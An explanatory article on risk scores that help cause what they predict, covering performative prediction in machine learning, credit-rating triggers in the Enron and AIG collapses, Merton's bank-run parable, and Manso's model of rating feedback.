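# Risk scores that trigger the outcomes they predict, from credit ratings to AI

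## When does a risk score bring about what it predicts?

A lender that expects a loan applicant to default will usually charge a higher interest rate to make up for loans that go unpaid. A five-year loan of $10,000 costs about $212 a month at 10% interest and about $294 at 25%. Some people who could afford the smaller payment cannot afford the larger one, so the lender's estimate helps cause the default the lender predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that introduced this kind of feedback to machine learning, uses the same example.

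The lender's estimate is a risk score, a number or grade for how likely a bad outcome is. Banks score borrowers, hospitals score patients, courts score defendants, and credit rating agencies score companies and countries. People often act on a score at a threshold, a value at which they start to treat the scored person, firm, country or system differently. A bank might refuse every applicant whose estimated risk of default exceeds 20%. A trigger is a contract term, rule or procedure that requires an action when the score crosses a threshold.

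A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if their response makes it less likely. In machine learning, the term "performative prediction" covers both, along with any other case in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes loan applicants who change their payment patterns because they know a model is watching, which makes the correlations the model learned less reliable.

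Whether a risk score brings about or prevents the outcome it predicts depends on how people act on it. Some US school districts estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with a low chance, hoping to prove the forecast wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital scores. A high risk of readmission prompts follow-up care that can keep the patient out of hospital, while a high risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Predictions used in lending can also have either effect. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender that offers more cheap loans because its model predicts smaller risks, and some people who had looked risky then manage to repay them.

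A higher interest rate can also raise a lender's default rate without harming any borrower's ability to pay. In the stylised loan market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), safer borrowers are quicker to leave the market when loans become expensive, while riskier ones stay. The overall default rate therefore rises, even though each remaining borrower is exactly as likely to default as before. A lender who looks only at the overall rate can't tell whether the higher interest rate changed who borrowed or caused borrowers to default.

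### Credit ratings

The best-studied risk score is the credit rating, an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Three private companies, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, issue most of the ratings that investors use. They grade companies, banks, cities and national governments, as well as individual bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds to investors in 1909. Since about 1970, the agencies have mostly charged borrowers instead, which gives them a commercial reason to keep borrowers happy. They also publish some ratings that nobody requested.

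| S&P | Moody's | Rough meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong capacity to repay |
| AA+, AA, AA- | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | Very strong |
| A+, A, A- | A1, A2, A3 | Strong |
| BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | Adequate; the lowest investment grades |
| BB+, BB, BB- | Ba1, Ba2, Ba3 | Speculative |
| B+, B, B- | B1, B2, B3 | Highly speculative |
| CCC+ down to C | Caa1 down to C | Very weak, or close to default |
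| D | Usually Ca or C | In default |

One step on this scale is a notch, and a downgrade is a cut of one or more notches. Ratings of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or better count as investment grade, and lower ratings are called speculative grade, high yield or junk. The agency judges the gap between BBB- and BB+ to be one notch of risk like any other, but many rules and contracts use it as their threshold. The grades mainly rank borrowers by risk, and the agencies do not promise that a given share of BBB borrowers will default.

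Investors charge for risk through the yield, the annual return they require to hold a bond. Suppose a safe one-year bond pays 4%, and the holder of a risky one would recover 40% of the promised payment after a default. If the chance of default is 2%, the risky bond must offer a yield of about 5.3% for its average return to match that of the safe bond. If the chance is 10%, it must offer about 10.6%. Actual yields also compensate investors for uncertainty and for the risk that the bond will be hard to sell. A rise in yield makes new borrowing more expensive for the company but does not change the payments on fixed-rate bonds it has already sold, so a downgrade does the most harm when large debts are about to fall due and the company must replace them.

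### Beliefs, contracts and rules

A rating can affect a borrower by changing what investors believe. Investors may learn something new from a downgrade, or they may sell because they expect others to sell. Either way, the bond's price drops and new borrowing costs more. If investors already knew the bad news and don't expect others to react, the downgrade should have little effect through this channel.

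A loan agreement may require the borrower to repay early, pay more interest or hand over collateral (assets the lender can keep after a default) if the borrower's credit rating falls below a stated grade. The borrower then needs cash at once, and the lender can demand it even if both think the rating agency made a mistake. Downgrades triggered terms like these at the energy company Enron and the insurer AIG.

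Laws and official rules are the remaining channel. A regulator may forbid a fund to hold bonds below investment grade, so the fund manager has to sell any that are downgraded below that level. A regulator may also require a bank to fund itself with more of its shareholders' money when the bonds it owns lose their rating. Several channels can operate together, because investors who know about the contracts and rules will sell before they take effect.

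The sociologist Michael Biggs, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), draws a similar distinction for self-fulfilling prophecies in general. In some, the target comes to accept the belief, as when a student stops studying after coming to share a teacher's view that the student is dim. In others, the believer's conduct changes what the target can do, whatever the target thinks, as when the student learns less because the teacher assigns easier material. Contract and rule triggers are of the second kind. For a prophecy to count as self-fulfilling, Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the causal order and think the belief merely reflected the facts. A rating trigger that all parties understand would fail that test, even though it would still raise the chance of default. The machine-learning definition would include it, because that definition doesn't depend on what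 anyone understands.

### Predicting, worsening and causing

People arguing about ratings tend to conflate three claims: that the score predicted the event, that the score made the event worse, and that the event would not have happened without the score. One of these can be true when another is false. Suppose that an agency downgrades 100 companies and 30 of them default within two years, compared with 2% of companies that kept their ratings. The downgrades predicted default well. If only 20 of the 100 would have defaulted without a downgrade, then the downgrades also made matters worse, by raising the default rate from 20% to 30%. And if no downgrade saved a company, for instance by frightening its managers into selling assets in time, then 10 of the 30 defaults would not have happened without the downgrade, though nobody can tell which 10 from the list of defaults.

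A downgrade can also do harm without causing an additional default, by making a default happen sooner or increasing the losses from it. So a downgrade may have done damage even if the borrower was already in trouble. But a large number of defaults after downgrades is not enough to show that the downgrades did damage.

An accurate risk score may or may not have caused the outcome it predicted. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen consider a defendant whom a court jails after a high reoffending score, and who later commits crimes mainly because of the effects of prison. The score classified the defendant correctly, but for the wrong reason. A counterfactual test separates the cases. Biggs states it in terms of belief, asking whether the outcome would change if the belief were different and everything else stayed the same.

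Researchers have run that test on teachers by picking students at random, telling the teachers that these students had unusual promise, and comparing their later test results with those of the other students. Biggs reports that under the most favourable conditions, the selected students scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher on IQ tests, enough to put 63% of them above the comparison group's median. In ordinary classrooms, however, teachers' expectations mostly match students' earlier results. Although expectations do have an effect, most of the agreement between what teachers expect and how students perform comes from teachers judging correctly. Separating a prediction's effect from its accuracy is much harder for credit ratings, because agencies do not assign downgrades at random.

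### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads to behaviour which makes it true. His example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is an invented Last National Bank, which in 1932 is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the withdrawals ruin the bank, and the depositors conclude that they were right to worry. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. In a footnote he names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but does not pursue it.

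Merton used the bank as a parable for racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes, and this exclusion left many of those workers with few ways to earn a living except strikebreaking. Merton had something close to a counterfactual, because Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

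For banks, Merton pointed to federal deposit insurance, which removed depositors' reason to run. An average of 2,276 banks a year suspended operations in the four years around the 1929 crash, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the insurance began. But other banking laws were introduced at the same time and the economy eventually recovered, so the drop does not show how many sound banks had failed because of rumours.

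Economic historians have since tried to measure this and found that cases like Merton's parable are rare. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews 160 years of American evidence with the help of a simple model. For example, a bank might owe depositors $90 million and hold $10 million in cash, with the rest of its money out in loans. After paying out the cash, it still owes $80 million. If the loans are worth less than that, the bank is insolvent and will fail with or without a run. If a run forces the bank to close and the loans lose a fifth of their value in the process, loans worth $100 million or more beforehand would still cover the debt. A run therefore causes the failure only when the loans are worth between $80 million and $100 million, because the bank would have survived if depositors had stayed calm.

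Most failed banks seem to have been below the lower line. Banks that failed with a run had finances about as weak as those that failed without one, and creditors of failed banks recovered, on average, 75% of what they were owed. In the model, a bank with that recovery rate was solvent before it closed only if closure destroyed at least a quarter of the value of its loans. Examiners at the time rarely named runs as the main cause of a failure, except in the Great Depression.

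Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, then used large language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks suffered runs too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but a run typically ended in failure only where the bank was already weak. Kevin Stein of the consulting firm Klaros Group largely agreed in American Banker's *Why do banks fail?*, but added that it usually still takes a run to make a failing bank collapse. His point concerns when and how a bank fails, and is compatible with the view that most of these banks were doomed. Similarly, a default that follows a downgrade was not necessarily caused by it, because agencies mostly downgrade borrowers who are already getting weaker.

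### Can a published forecast be correct?

Under fairly mild conditions, there is a forecast that will come true even though publishing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon showed this for election polls in 1954, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed it for prices. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts could not come true, because the public would react to them.

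*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short version of the argument. If *p* is the published forecast and *R(p)* is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast is correct when *R(p) = p*. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so *R(p)* cannot be below *p* when *p* is 0 or above it when *p* is 1. If *R* is continuous (has no jumps), it must therefore equal *p* for at least one value of *p* in that range. For example, if a lender's default rate is *R(p) = 0.06 + 0.6p*, a published risk of 10% leads to defaults of 12%, and a published risk of 20% leads to defaults of 18%. The forecast and the outcome agree at 15%.

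The argument can fail when decisions depend on a threshold, because outcomes can then jump. For example, a hospital might give extra care to patients whose predicted risk of returning is 50% or more. If that care cuts the return rate in a group of similar patients from 60% to 20%, no single score for the group can be right, because 60% return if the score is below 50% and only 20% return if it is 50% or higher. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can solve this problem by randomising, and can find suitable forecasts efficiently from data. The hospital could randomly give three quarters of these patients a score of 49.9% and the rest 50%. Half of all the patients would then return, in line with the average score. This accuracy is limited, since patients with nearly identical scores would return at rates of 60% and 20%.

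The 1954 result is also hard for a forecaster to apply. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding the right number requires knowing *R*, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market model with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

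A correct forecast is not necessarily a good one to publish, either. Perdomo constructs cases in which the forecasts match the outcomes but explain none of the variation in them. The lender above has a milder version of this problem. At the correct score of 15%, 15% of borrowers default. If the lender had treated them all as safe, 6% would have defaulted, though it would have charged nothing extra to cover those losses. The lender's records show 15% of loans failing at a score of 15%, so nobody could tell from them that a 6% default rate was possible.

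## What happened at Enron and AIG when a downgrade triggered payments?

The mildest common rating trigger raises the borrower's interest rate. Banks usually write it into a loan as a pricing grid, which lists an interest rate for each rating. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Credit Cliff Dynamic When Rating Agencies Pull the Trigger* gives the example of Lucent Technologies, a telecoms equipment maker. When S&P cut Lucent to BB+ in June 2001, the interest rate on a $6.5 billion credit facility rose. If the facility were fully drawn, each extra quarter of a percentage point would cost about $16 million a year, which a borrower can pay gradually out of its income.

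A collateral trigger works faster. Companies that trade energy or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) come to owe one another money as prices move. Trading partners often don't require a highly rated company to secure these debts, but after a downgrade they can demand cash or safe bonds as collateral. The company gets the collateral back if it meets its obligations, but until then it cannot use it to pay anyone else.

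The harshest triggers let lenders demand early repayment. A bank may be able to demand its whole loan back at once, which lawyers call acceleration. Bondholders may gain a "put", the right to sell their bonds back to the company at a set price. A company with $1 billion due in nine years can then owe it within days.

Each lender wants a trigger because it hopes to get out before the others. Suppose a company has $100 million in cash and owes $50 million to each of ten lenders. If only one lender has a trigger, it can recover its money, but if all ten do, they can together demand $500 million, and the company goes bankrupt with most of them unpaid. Pamela Stumpp of Moody's described the result to the magazine CFO as "mutual assured destruction". Her example was the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, where a downgrade allowed banks to stop funding the company's commercial paper, a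 form of short-term borrowing. When the company failed to repay that paper, it also defaulted on several longer-term debts with terms linked to the paper, and it filed for bankruptcy.

### Enron, October to December 2001

Enron was a Houston pipeline company that had become a trader of energy contracts. In early 2000, all three agencies rated it BBB+ or Baa1, three notches above junk. It needed an investment-grade rating to borrow and to keep its trading partners, and it lobbied the agencies for an upgrade. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, reconstructs how Enron lost its existing rating.

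| Date in 2001 | Agency | Change | Notches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 October | Moody's | Baa1 to Baa2 | 1 |
| 1 November | S&P | BBB+ to BBB | 1 |
| 5 November | Fitch | BBB+ to BBB- | 2 |
| 9 November | Moody's | Baa2 to Baa3 | 1 |
| 9 November | S&P | BBB to BBB- | 1 |
| 28 November | Moody's | Baa3 to B2 | 5 |
| 28 November | S&P | BBB- to B- | 6 |
| 28 November | Fitch | BBB- to CC | More than 8 |

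The trouble became public on 16 October, when Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. The next day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, began to investigate, and Fastow resigned on 24 October. Enron then drew down all its bank credit lines because it was struggling to sell commercial paper. According to the Senate staff, the rating agencies acted only when they learned that Enron was about to draw on them. On 1 November, Enron pledged two of its pipelines for a further $1 billion of credit, as reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron procures a new $1 billion credit facility*.

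S&P's downgrade on 9 November left Enron at BBB-, still investment grade, but it set off a trigger that required Enron to repay a note of about $690 million or put up collateral for it by 26 November. Enron revealed this only on 19 November, in a quarterly filing that surprised all three agencies. Their analysts knew of other triggers at Enron but had never asked whether there were more. Enron officials told S&P that current management had not known about this one until the lenders' trustee used it. On 21 November, the lenders agreed to wait until mid-December.

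The same filing disclosed a much larger sum that would fall due if Enron lost its investment grade. Reported figures differ because they cover different debts. Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001) reports that Enron might have to repay, refinance or sell facilities totalling $3.9 billion. This included debts of $2.4 billion at Osprey and $915 million at Marlin, two trusts that Enron had set up outside its own balance sheet, and about $600 million in other facilities. De Rouffignac (2001), in *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk*, and other reporters gave the amount triggered on 28 November as $3.3 billion, which is the Osprey and Marlin debt alone. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes the $3.9 billion as additional to the $690 million note, which makes about $4.6 billion in all.

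The triggers on the two trusts also required Enron's share price to be below $59.78 for Osprey and $34.13 for Marlin. On 19 November it was $9.06, so only Enron's credit rating still kept the triggers from being met. Enron had planned to repay the trusts, if it ever needed to, by issuing shares and making up any shortfall in cash. Raising $3.3 billion would have taken about 366 million new shares at $9.06, and nearly 2.9 billion at $1.15, the price on the morning of 28 November.

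### The merger and the rating

By early November, Enron's best hope was a takeover by Dynegy, a smaller rival. The deal was to bring in $1.5 billion of new equity from the oil company ChevronTexaco and $1 billion of secured loans from JP Morgan Chase and Citigroup. All three rating agencies told the Senate staff that they kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November solely because of the merger.

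But the merger also depended on the rating. According to Moody's account in *Testimony of John Diaz* (Diaz, 2002), the original merger and loan agreements allowed Dynegy and the banks to withdraw if Enron fell below investment grade. Moody's thought that clauses like these made the merger less likely to go through, so on 8 November it decided to cut Enron to Ba2, which is junk. The cut would have allowed Dynegy and the banks to withdraw, and their departure would have made the junk rating look correct.

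When Moody's called Enron with the decision, Enron said the terms were about to improve, and Moody's held off on announcing it. Senior executives at both banks also contacted Moody's. The parties then removed the rating triggers from the agreements, and the banks promised $500 million in equity. Moody's instead cut Enron's rating by one notch, to Baa3. The trigger had given the banks a reason to press Moody's, which gained influence over the terms of a merger.

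The rescue failed over the following two weeks. Enron was using up cash quickly, and the merger partners began to renegotiate. On 25 November, Enron told Moody's to expect $1 billion in new equity and perhaps another $1 billion in credit lines. The document Moody's received the next day offered far less equity and again contained a rating trigger. The banks would not provide the credit lines. Moody's rating committee voted unanimously on 27 November to cut Enron to B2, and announced the decision on the 28th.

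Accounts differ on whether Dynegy or the agencies moved first that day. Jorion (2007), in *2008's new fad*, writes that Dynegy cancelled the merger and the agencies then downgraded Enron. Reports from that day put the downgrade first. The Las Vegas Sun's *Downgrade could kill merger* (2001), published that morning, described the deal as in doubt after S&P's cut, and de Rouffignac quoted an analyst who predicted that Dynegy would walk away. The downgrade may therefore have helped end the merger, though the agencies made it because they already expected the merger to fail. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. It was the largest company in American history to do so at the time.

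### Would Enron have survived without the triggers?

Enron probably would not have survived without the triggers either, because it owed far more than they could make due early. Credit Suisse First Boston's *Market Flash* (2001) of 21 November counted $9.3 billion in debts and other obligations that Enron had scheduled for the next twelve months. About $3 billion of this was due in the last quarter of 2001. The bank could not identify roughly $700 million of that quarter's debt, which may have been the triggered note, but more than $8.6 billion would have remained without it. The list also included $1.8 billion of Osprey notes due in the third quarter of 2002, so the downgrade brought forward some payments that Enron owed within a year anyway.

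The $690 million note looks even less important, because Enron went bankrupt before the extended deadline and never had to pay it. An analyst quoted in Fox News's *Enron Hits Decade Low After Debt Warning* (2001) thought Enron could have paid, since it had access to more than $3 billion in cash. Disclosing the note may have done more damage than the debt itself, because it gave investors and trading partners another reason to wonder what else Enron had not told them.

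Enron's trading partners could stop dealing with it even if their contracts had no triggers. Credit Suisse First Boston had heard that fewer companies were willing to deal with Enron, even in short-term contracts. Diaz testified that Enron's wholesale trading business was consuming large amounts of cash. Contracts without triggers would have spared Enron some sudden demands for payment, but its partners would still have read about the downgrade and the reasons for it.

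Fraud makes it even harder to blame the rating for Enron's collapse. On 8 November, Enron restated more than four years of accounts, lowering its past profits by about $586 million and raising its debt by $2.59 billion. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Enron Collapse*, concluded that the company was in terrible financial shape as early as 2000 and had manipulated its accounts to hide it. In testimony to the Senate, Standard & Poor's accused Enron of "direct and deliberate misrepresentations" to its analysts. The ratings had been too high because the agencies relied on false information. The Senate staff thought the agencies could have found more of the truth if they had read Enron's filings carefully and pressed its managers for answers.

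The best argument that the triggers mattered is that the clauses linking the Dynegy merger to Enron's rating made the deal less likely to be completed. A completed merger might have given Enron's creditors a stronger company to pay them. But Dynegy had its own reasons to leave. Jorion reports that it accused Enron of misrepresenting its finances. A merger could also have passed Enron's losses on to Dynegy without reducing them.

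In December 2001, S&P analyst Solomon Samson wrote that Enron's loss of trading business, after partners lost confidence in its accounts, was enough on its own to explain the fall in its rating. A month later, S&P stated that triggers had "contributed significantly to Enron's default". Both can be right if the triggers hastened a default that was already likely. With $9.3 billion falling due, a shrinking business and false accounts, Enron would most likely have failed within months even without the triggers.

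### Ratings that count their own effects

Samson's commentary, which Jorion quotes at length, appeared on 12 December 2001, ten days after Enron's bankruptcy, when critics were accusing the rating agencies of having caused it. It dealt with what S&P calls a credit cliff, where one event makes a company's ability to repay collapse instead of weakening gradually. Samson worried most about companies that had "tied [their] fate to maintaining a certain rating". He saw little danger if a downgrade only raised a company's interest rate. But if it forced the company to repay large debts or post new collateral, a cut of a single notch could lead to a cash shortage and even default.

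This creates a circular problem for the agency. Suppose the company's condition justifies a cut from BBB- to BB+, but the cut will trigger payments that the company cannot make. Once the agency makes the cut, BB+ is too high. Samson concluded that the agency would have to make a larger initial cut, follow it quickly with others, or both. That may be why S&P cut Enron by six notches in a single day, although S&P had also just stopped counting on the merger that had been supporting the rating.

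An agency could instead lower ratings in advance for companies with dangerous triggers. Samson told CFO that this led to "a paradox", because downgrading a company already at BBB- would itself set off the trigger. Moody's decided to accept that risk. It would assume in its stress tests that the triggers had gone off, and it would not hold back a downgrade to spare a company the consequences.

Moody's (2002) asked 1,867 American debt issuers outside the financial sector about such clauses. It analysed replies from 771 companies rated Ba1 or higher, meaning investment grade or one notch below. Of these, 675 (87.5%) reported at least one rating trigger. They listed 2,819 triggers with 3,681 possible effects, since one trigger can have several effects as a rating falls.

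| Effect of the trigger | Number | Share of all effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provide collateral, a letter of credit or a bond | 794 | 21.6% |
| Pay a different interest rate | 776 | 21.1% |
| Buy outside insurance | 440 | 12.0% |
| End a contract, mostly swaps | 313 | 8.5% |
| Default | 194 | 5.3% |
| Repay a bank loan early | 148 | 4.0% |
| Buy back bonds | 110 | 3.0% |

The remaining effects were mostly rarer or milder. Default, early repayment and bond buybacks made up about 12% of the total. One retailer is overrepresented in the count because its 402 leases all contained a clause about insurance. But some companies reported only "multiple occurrences" of a clause without counting them, so Moody's thought its total was too low.

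In their SEC filings, companies had disclosed only 22.5% of the triggers, or 10.9% excluding clauses that only change an interest rate. Some companies discovered triggers when they searched their contracts to answer the survey. Others found that they could not safely comply with the triggers they knew about. Northern Border Partners, for instance, had to offer to buy back $475 million of notes if it lost investment grade, but doing so would have put it in default on its bank loans.

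The 87.5% figure comes from Moody's, which counted every trigger, including those that cost little, so it is a poor measure of how many companies were in danger. S&P looked for companies that were close to a trigger with serious consequences. Of the 1,000 American and European companies it surveyed, about half had some liability that could grow in bad times, but only 23 were seriously vulnerable, according to domain-b's *Few US, European firms hang at credit cliff* (2002). Dynegy was one of the 23.

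The clauses were still in use in 2007, when Moody's counted 119 of them among American life insurers and reinsurers, down from 131 a year earlier (ThinkAdvisor, *Moody's Rating Triggers in Contracts Declined in 2007*, 2007). Moody's analyst Laura Bazer warned that the improvement might not last if the subprime mortgage crisis got worse.

### AIG, August and September 2008

American International Group (AIG), a global insurer, sold credit default swaps through its derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products. The seller of a credit default swap takes a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan goes bad. Many of AIG's swaps covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of other debts, in this case largely mortgages. GAO's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), an investigation by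 the US Congress's audit agency, explains that AIG had to give the buyers more collateral when the CDOs lost value or when AIG's own condition worsened.

These two causes of collateral calls are easy to confuse because many contracts combined them in one calculation. Suppose AIG had insured $1 billion of CDOs and, while its rating was high, owed no collateral for the first $50 million of any fall in their value. If the CDOs lost $200 million in value, AIG would owe $150 million in collateral. A downgrade that removed the allowance would add another $50 million, even if the CDOs' price did not move that day. The downgrade would determine when AIG had to provide the last $50 million, but AIG would owe no collateral if the CDOs had not lost value.

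By the end of July 2008, AIG had already posted about $16.5 billion on the swaps, mostly because mortgage securities had fallen in value. Its quarterly filing in August estimated that a downgrade would allow its partners to demand up to $13.3 billion more in collateral. AIG was then rated AA- at S&P and Aa3 at Moody's, far above junk. Enron's largest sums depended on keeping an investment-grade rating, but AIG's partners had set their thresholds much higher.

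On 15 September, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches to A-, Moody's cut it by two to A2, and Fitch cut it by two to A. AIG later reported that the downgrades had left it needing more than $20 billion at short notice, for collateral and for payments on contracts that its partners could now end. Its derivatives unit had to find about $32 billion over the next 15 days or so, which AIG attributed to the downgrades, further falls in market values and other factors. If the downgrades accounted for about $20 billion of that, the other causes accounted for about $12 billion, though the way the contracts worked makes any such split approximate.

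AIG had a separate problem in securities lending. Its life insurance companies lent bonds to banks and other borrowers, took cash as security, and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. Borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back, but AIG could now sell the mortgage securities only at a loss. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, told the Senate in 2009 that borrowers had demanded about $24 billion between 12 and 30 September 2008. They could do this without a rating trigger, although news of the downgrades gave them another reason to hurry.

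The Federal Reserve at first refused to help. AIG and Federal Reserve officials tried to arrange private loans, but GAO found that these efforts failed once the scale of the company's need became clearer. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

### Would AIG have needed a rescue without the triggers?

AIG escaped bankruptcy only because of the loan. Without rating triggers, it would probably still have needed public money, though perhaps not on 16 September. It would have needed roughly $20 billion less in the second half of September, but it would still have faced about $12 billion of other demands on the derivatives unit and $24 billion from securities lending, after posting billions in collateral over the summer. It would have had to raise this money in the week Lehman failed, when few lenders were willing to take risks.

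AIG's case is less clear than Enron's, since a smaller and slower demand for cash might have made a private rescue possible. Terms that spread collateral calls over several months would have helped. With more time, AIG could also have sold some of its valuable insurance businesses, and it had repaid the $85 billion facility by January 2011. These facts support the view that AIG's problem was more a shortage of cash than insolvency.

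The later stages of the rescue, however, suggest that AIG needed new capital because it had lost too much money, whereas a company that only lacks cash needs a loan. Besides the Federal Reserve's loans, the Treasury committed $40 billion in November 2008 and nearly $30 billion in April 2009 to buy AIG's preferred stock, a form of capital that can absorb losses. AIG lost $99 billion in 2008. Some of that loss reflected panic prices for mortgage securities, but GAO traced the losses that threatened to bankrupt the company to its swaps and its securities lending. AIG had used both to bet on mortgages before the downgrades of September 2008.

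AIG still faced the triggers after the first loan. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that AIG's ratings were a critical consideration in the aid they gave, because further downgrades would have strained its cash even more. In November, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York therefore financed a new company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the CDOs from AIG's swap partners. In return, the partners agreed to cancel the swaps, which ended AIG's duty to post collateral on them.

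## How can a good and a bad rating of the same borrower both be accurate?

Samson, at S&P, worried that a downgrade could weaken a company so much that even the new rating would be too high. The same circularity can make either of two ratings accurate for one company. Suppose a firm has to refinance a debt of 100 for a year. Lenders charge it 4% if its credit rating is high and 12% if it is low. Next year the firm will have between 100 and 150 in cash, with every amount in between equally likely, and it will default if the cash doesn't cover what it owes. The agency gives the high rating to firms whose chance of default is below 10%, and the low rating to all others.

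With the high rating, the firm owes 104. It defaults if its cash falls between 100 and 104, and the chance of that is 4 in 50, or 8%. With the low rating, it owes 112, and the chance of default is 12 in 50, or 24%.

| | High rating | Low rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rate | 4% | 12% |
| Amount owed next year | 104 | 112 |
| Chance of default if cash is between 100 and 150 | 8% | 24% |
| Chance of default if cash is between 98 and 148 | 12% | 28% |

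Either rating can be accurate because the rating itself affects the firm's risk. The risk is 8% if the agency gives the firm a high rating, which justifies the high rating, and 24% if the agency gives it a low one, which justifies the low rating. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that people respond to the score in ways that make it accurate.

The lenders need not be making a mistake either. Suppose bankruptcy is so costly that they recover only 66 when the firm defaults. On average, they get back 0.92 × 104 + 0.08 × 66 at 4% interest and 0.76 × 112 + 0.24 × 66 at 12%. Both sums come to 100.96, so the higher interest rate only makes up for the additional defaults. The firm's owners bear the cost, because after repaying the debt they keep an average of 21.2 with the high rating and 14.4 with the low one. The difference of about 6.7 is lost to the additional bankruptcies.

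Now suppose business gets slightly worse and the cash range drops by 2, to between 98 and 148. Even at 4% interest, the chance of default is now 12%, so the high rating is no longer accurate. The agency has to give the low rating, the interest rate goes up to 12%, and the chance of default jumps from 8% to 28%. If the interest rate had been fixed at 4%, the risk would have risen only to 12%, so the loss of cash accounts for 4 points of the 20-point increase and the higher interest rate for the other 16. If the cash range later recovers to between 100 and 150, the low rating will still be accurate, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to restore the high one.

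### Manso's model

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013) develops a full model of this problem. The firm in the example above defaults when it runs out of cash, but in Manso's model the shareholders choose when to default. The firm's cash flow rises and falls at random, and the interest rate on its debt rises when its rating falls. In a bad year, the shareholders can pay the interest with their own money, or they can stop paying and let the creditors take the firm. They choose the level of cash flow at which they will stop. The rating agency sets the cash flow required for each rating, and it wants every rating to match the firm's actual chance of default over a set period.

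The agency's standards and the shareholders' decision about when to default reinforce each other. If the agency requires more cash flow for each rating, the firm pays more interest in bad years, and its shareholders let it default sooner. That makes default more likely at every level of cash flow, so an accurate agency has to require more cash flow for each rating.

To find the equilibria, Manso starts with the most lenient possible rating agency, works out when the shareholders would default, adjusts the ratings to match, and repeats until nothing changes. The result, which he calls the soft-rating-agency equilibrium, has high ratings, low interest and few defaults. Starting with the harshest possible agency leads to the tough-rating-agency equilibrium. If the two equilibria are the same, there is only one accurate way to rate the firm. Otherwise, the soft equilibrium is the best and the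 tough one is the worst. Ratings are equally accurate in both, but the tough one wastes more money on bankruptcies.

A rating that affects a firm's interest rate can produce one equilibrium or several, depending on how the firm's cash flow behaves. Manso shows that there is only one if cash flow follows geometric Brownian motion, a standard assumption in finance under which a fall in cash flow has no tendency to reverse. He finds several when cash flow is mean-reverting, meaning it tends to return to a long-run average. In his numerical example, the average is 1, and the firm's after-tax interest payments are 0.75 with the high rating and 1.3 with the low one. At its average cash flow, the firm therefore makes money with the high rating and loses money with the low one. With the high rating, shareholders have a good reason to cover its losses through a bad spell. With the low rating, they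 can hope for an upgrade, but a tough agency demands a larger recovery before granting one, so they let the firm default early.

Manso assumes that bankruptcy destroys 20% of the value of the firm's assets. In the tough equilibrium, the present value of the expected bankruptcy cost is about 10% of the asset value. In the soft equilibrium, it is close to zero. These figures depend on parameters Manso picked for illustration and do not show how many real firms have two accurate ratings. Economists have looked for evidence of such double outcomes in governments' borrowing costs.

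### Should an agency downgrade a firm that fails a stress test?

Agencies have struggled with how to treat rating triggers. In December 2001, S&P wrote that a company's vulnerability to triggers typically did not influence its rating, because of the circularity. Manso objects that this must make some ratings inaccurate, since a firm with triggers will default sooner than an otherwise identical firm without them. S&P republished the commentary in October 2004 with a correction stating that ratings had always been able to reflect this vulnerability. Moody's also counts "the effect of the rating action on the issuer", according to a description of its methods quoted in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020).

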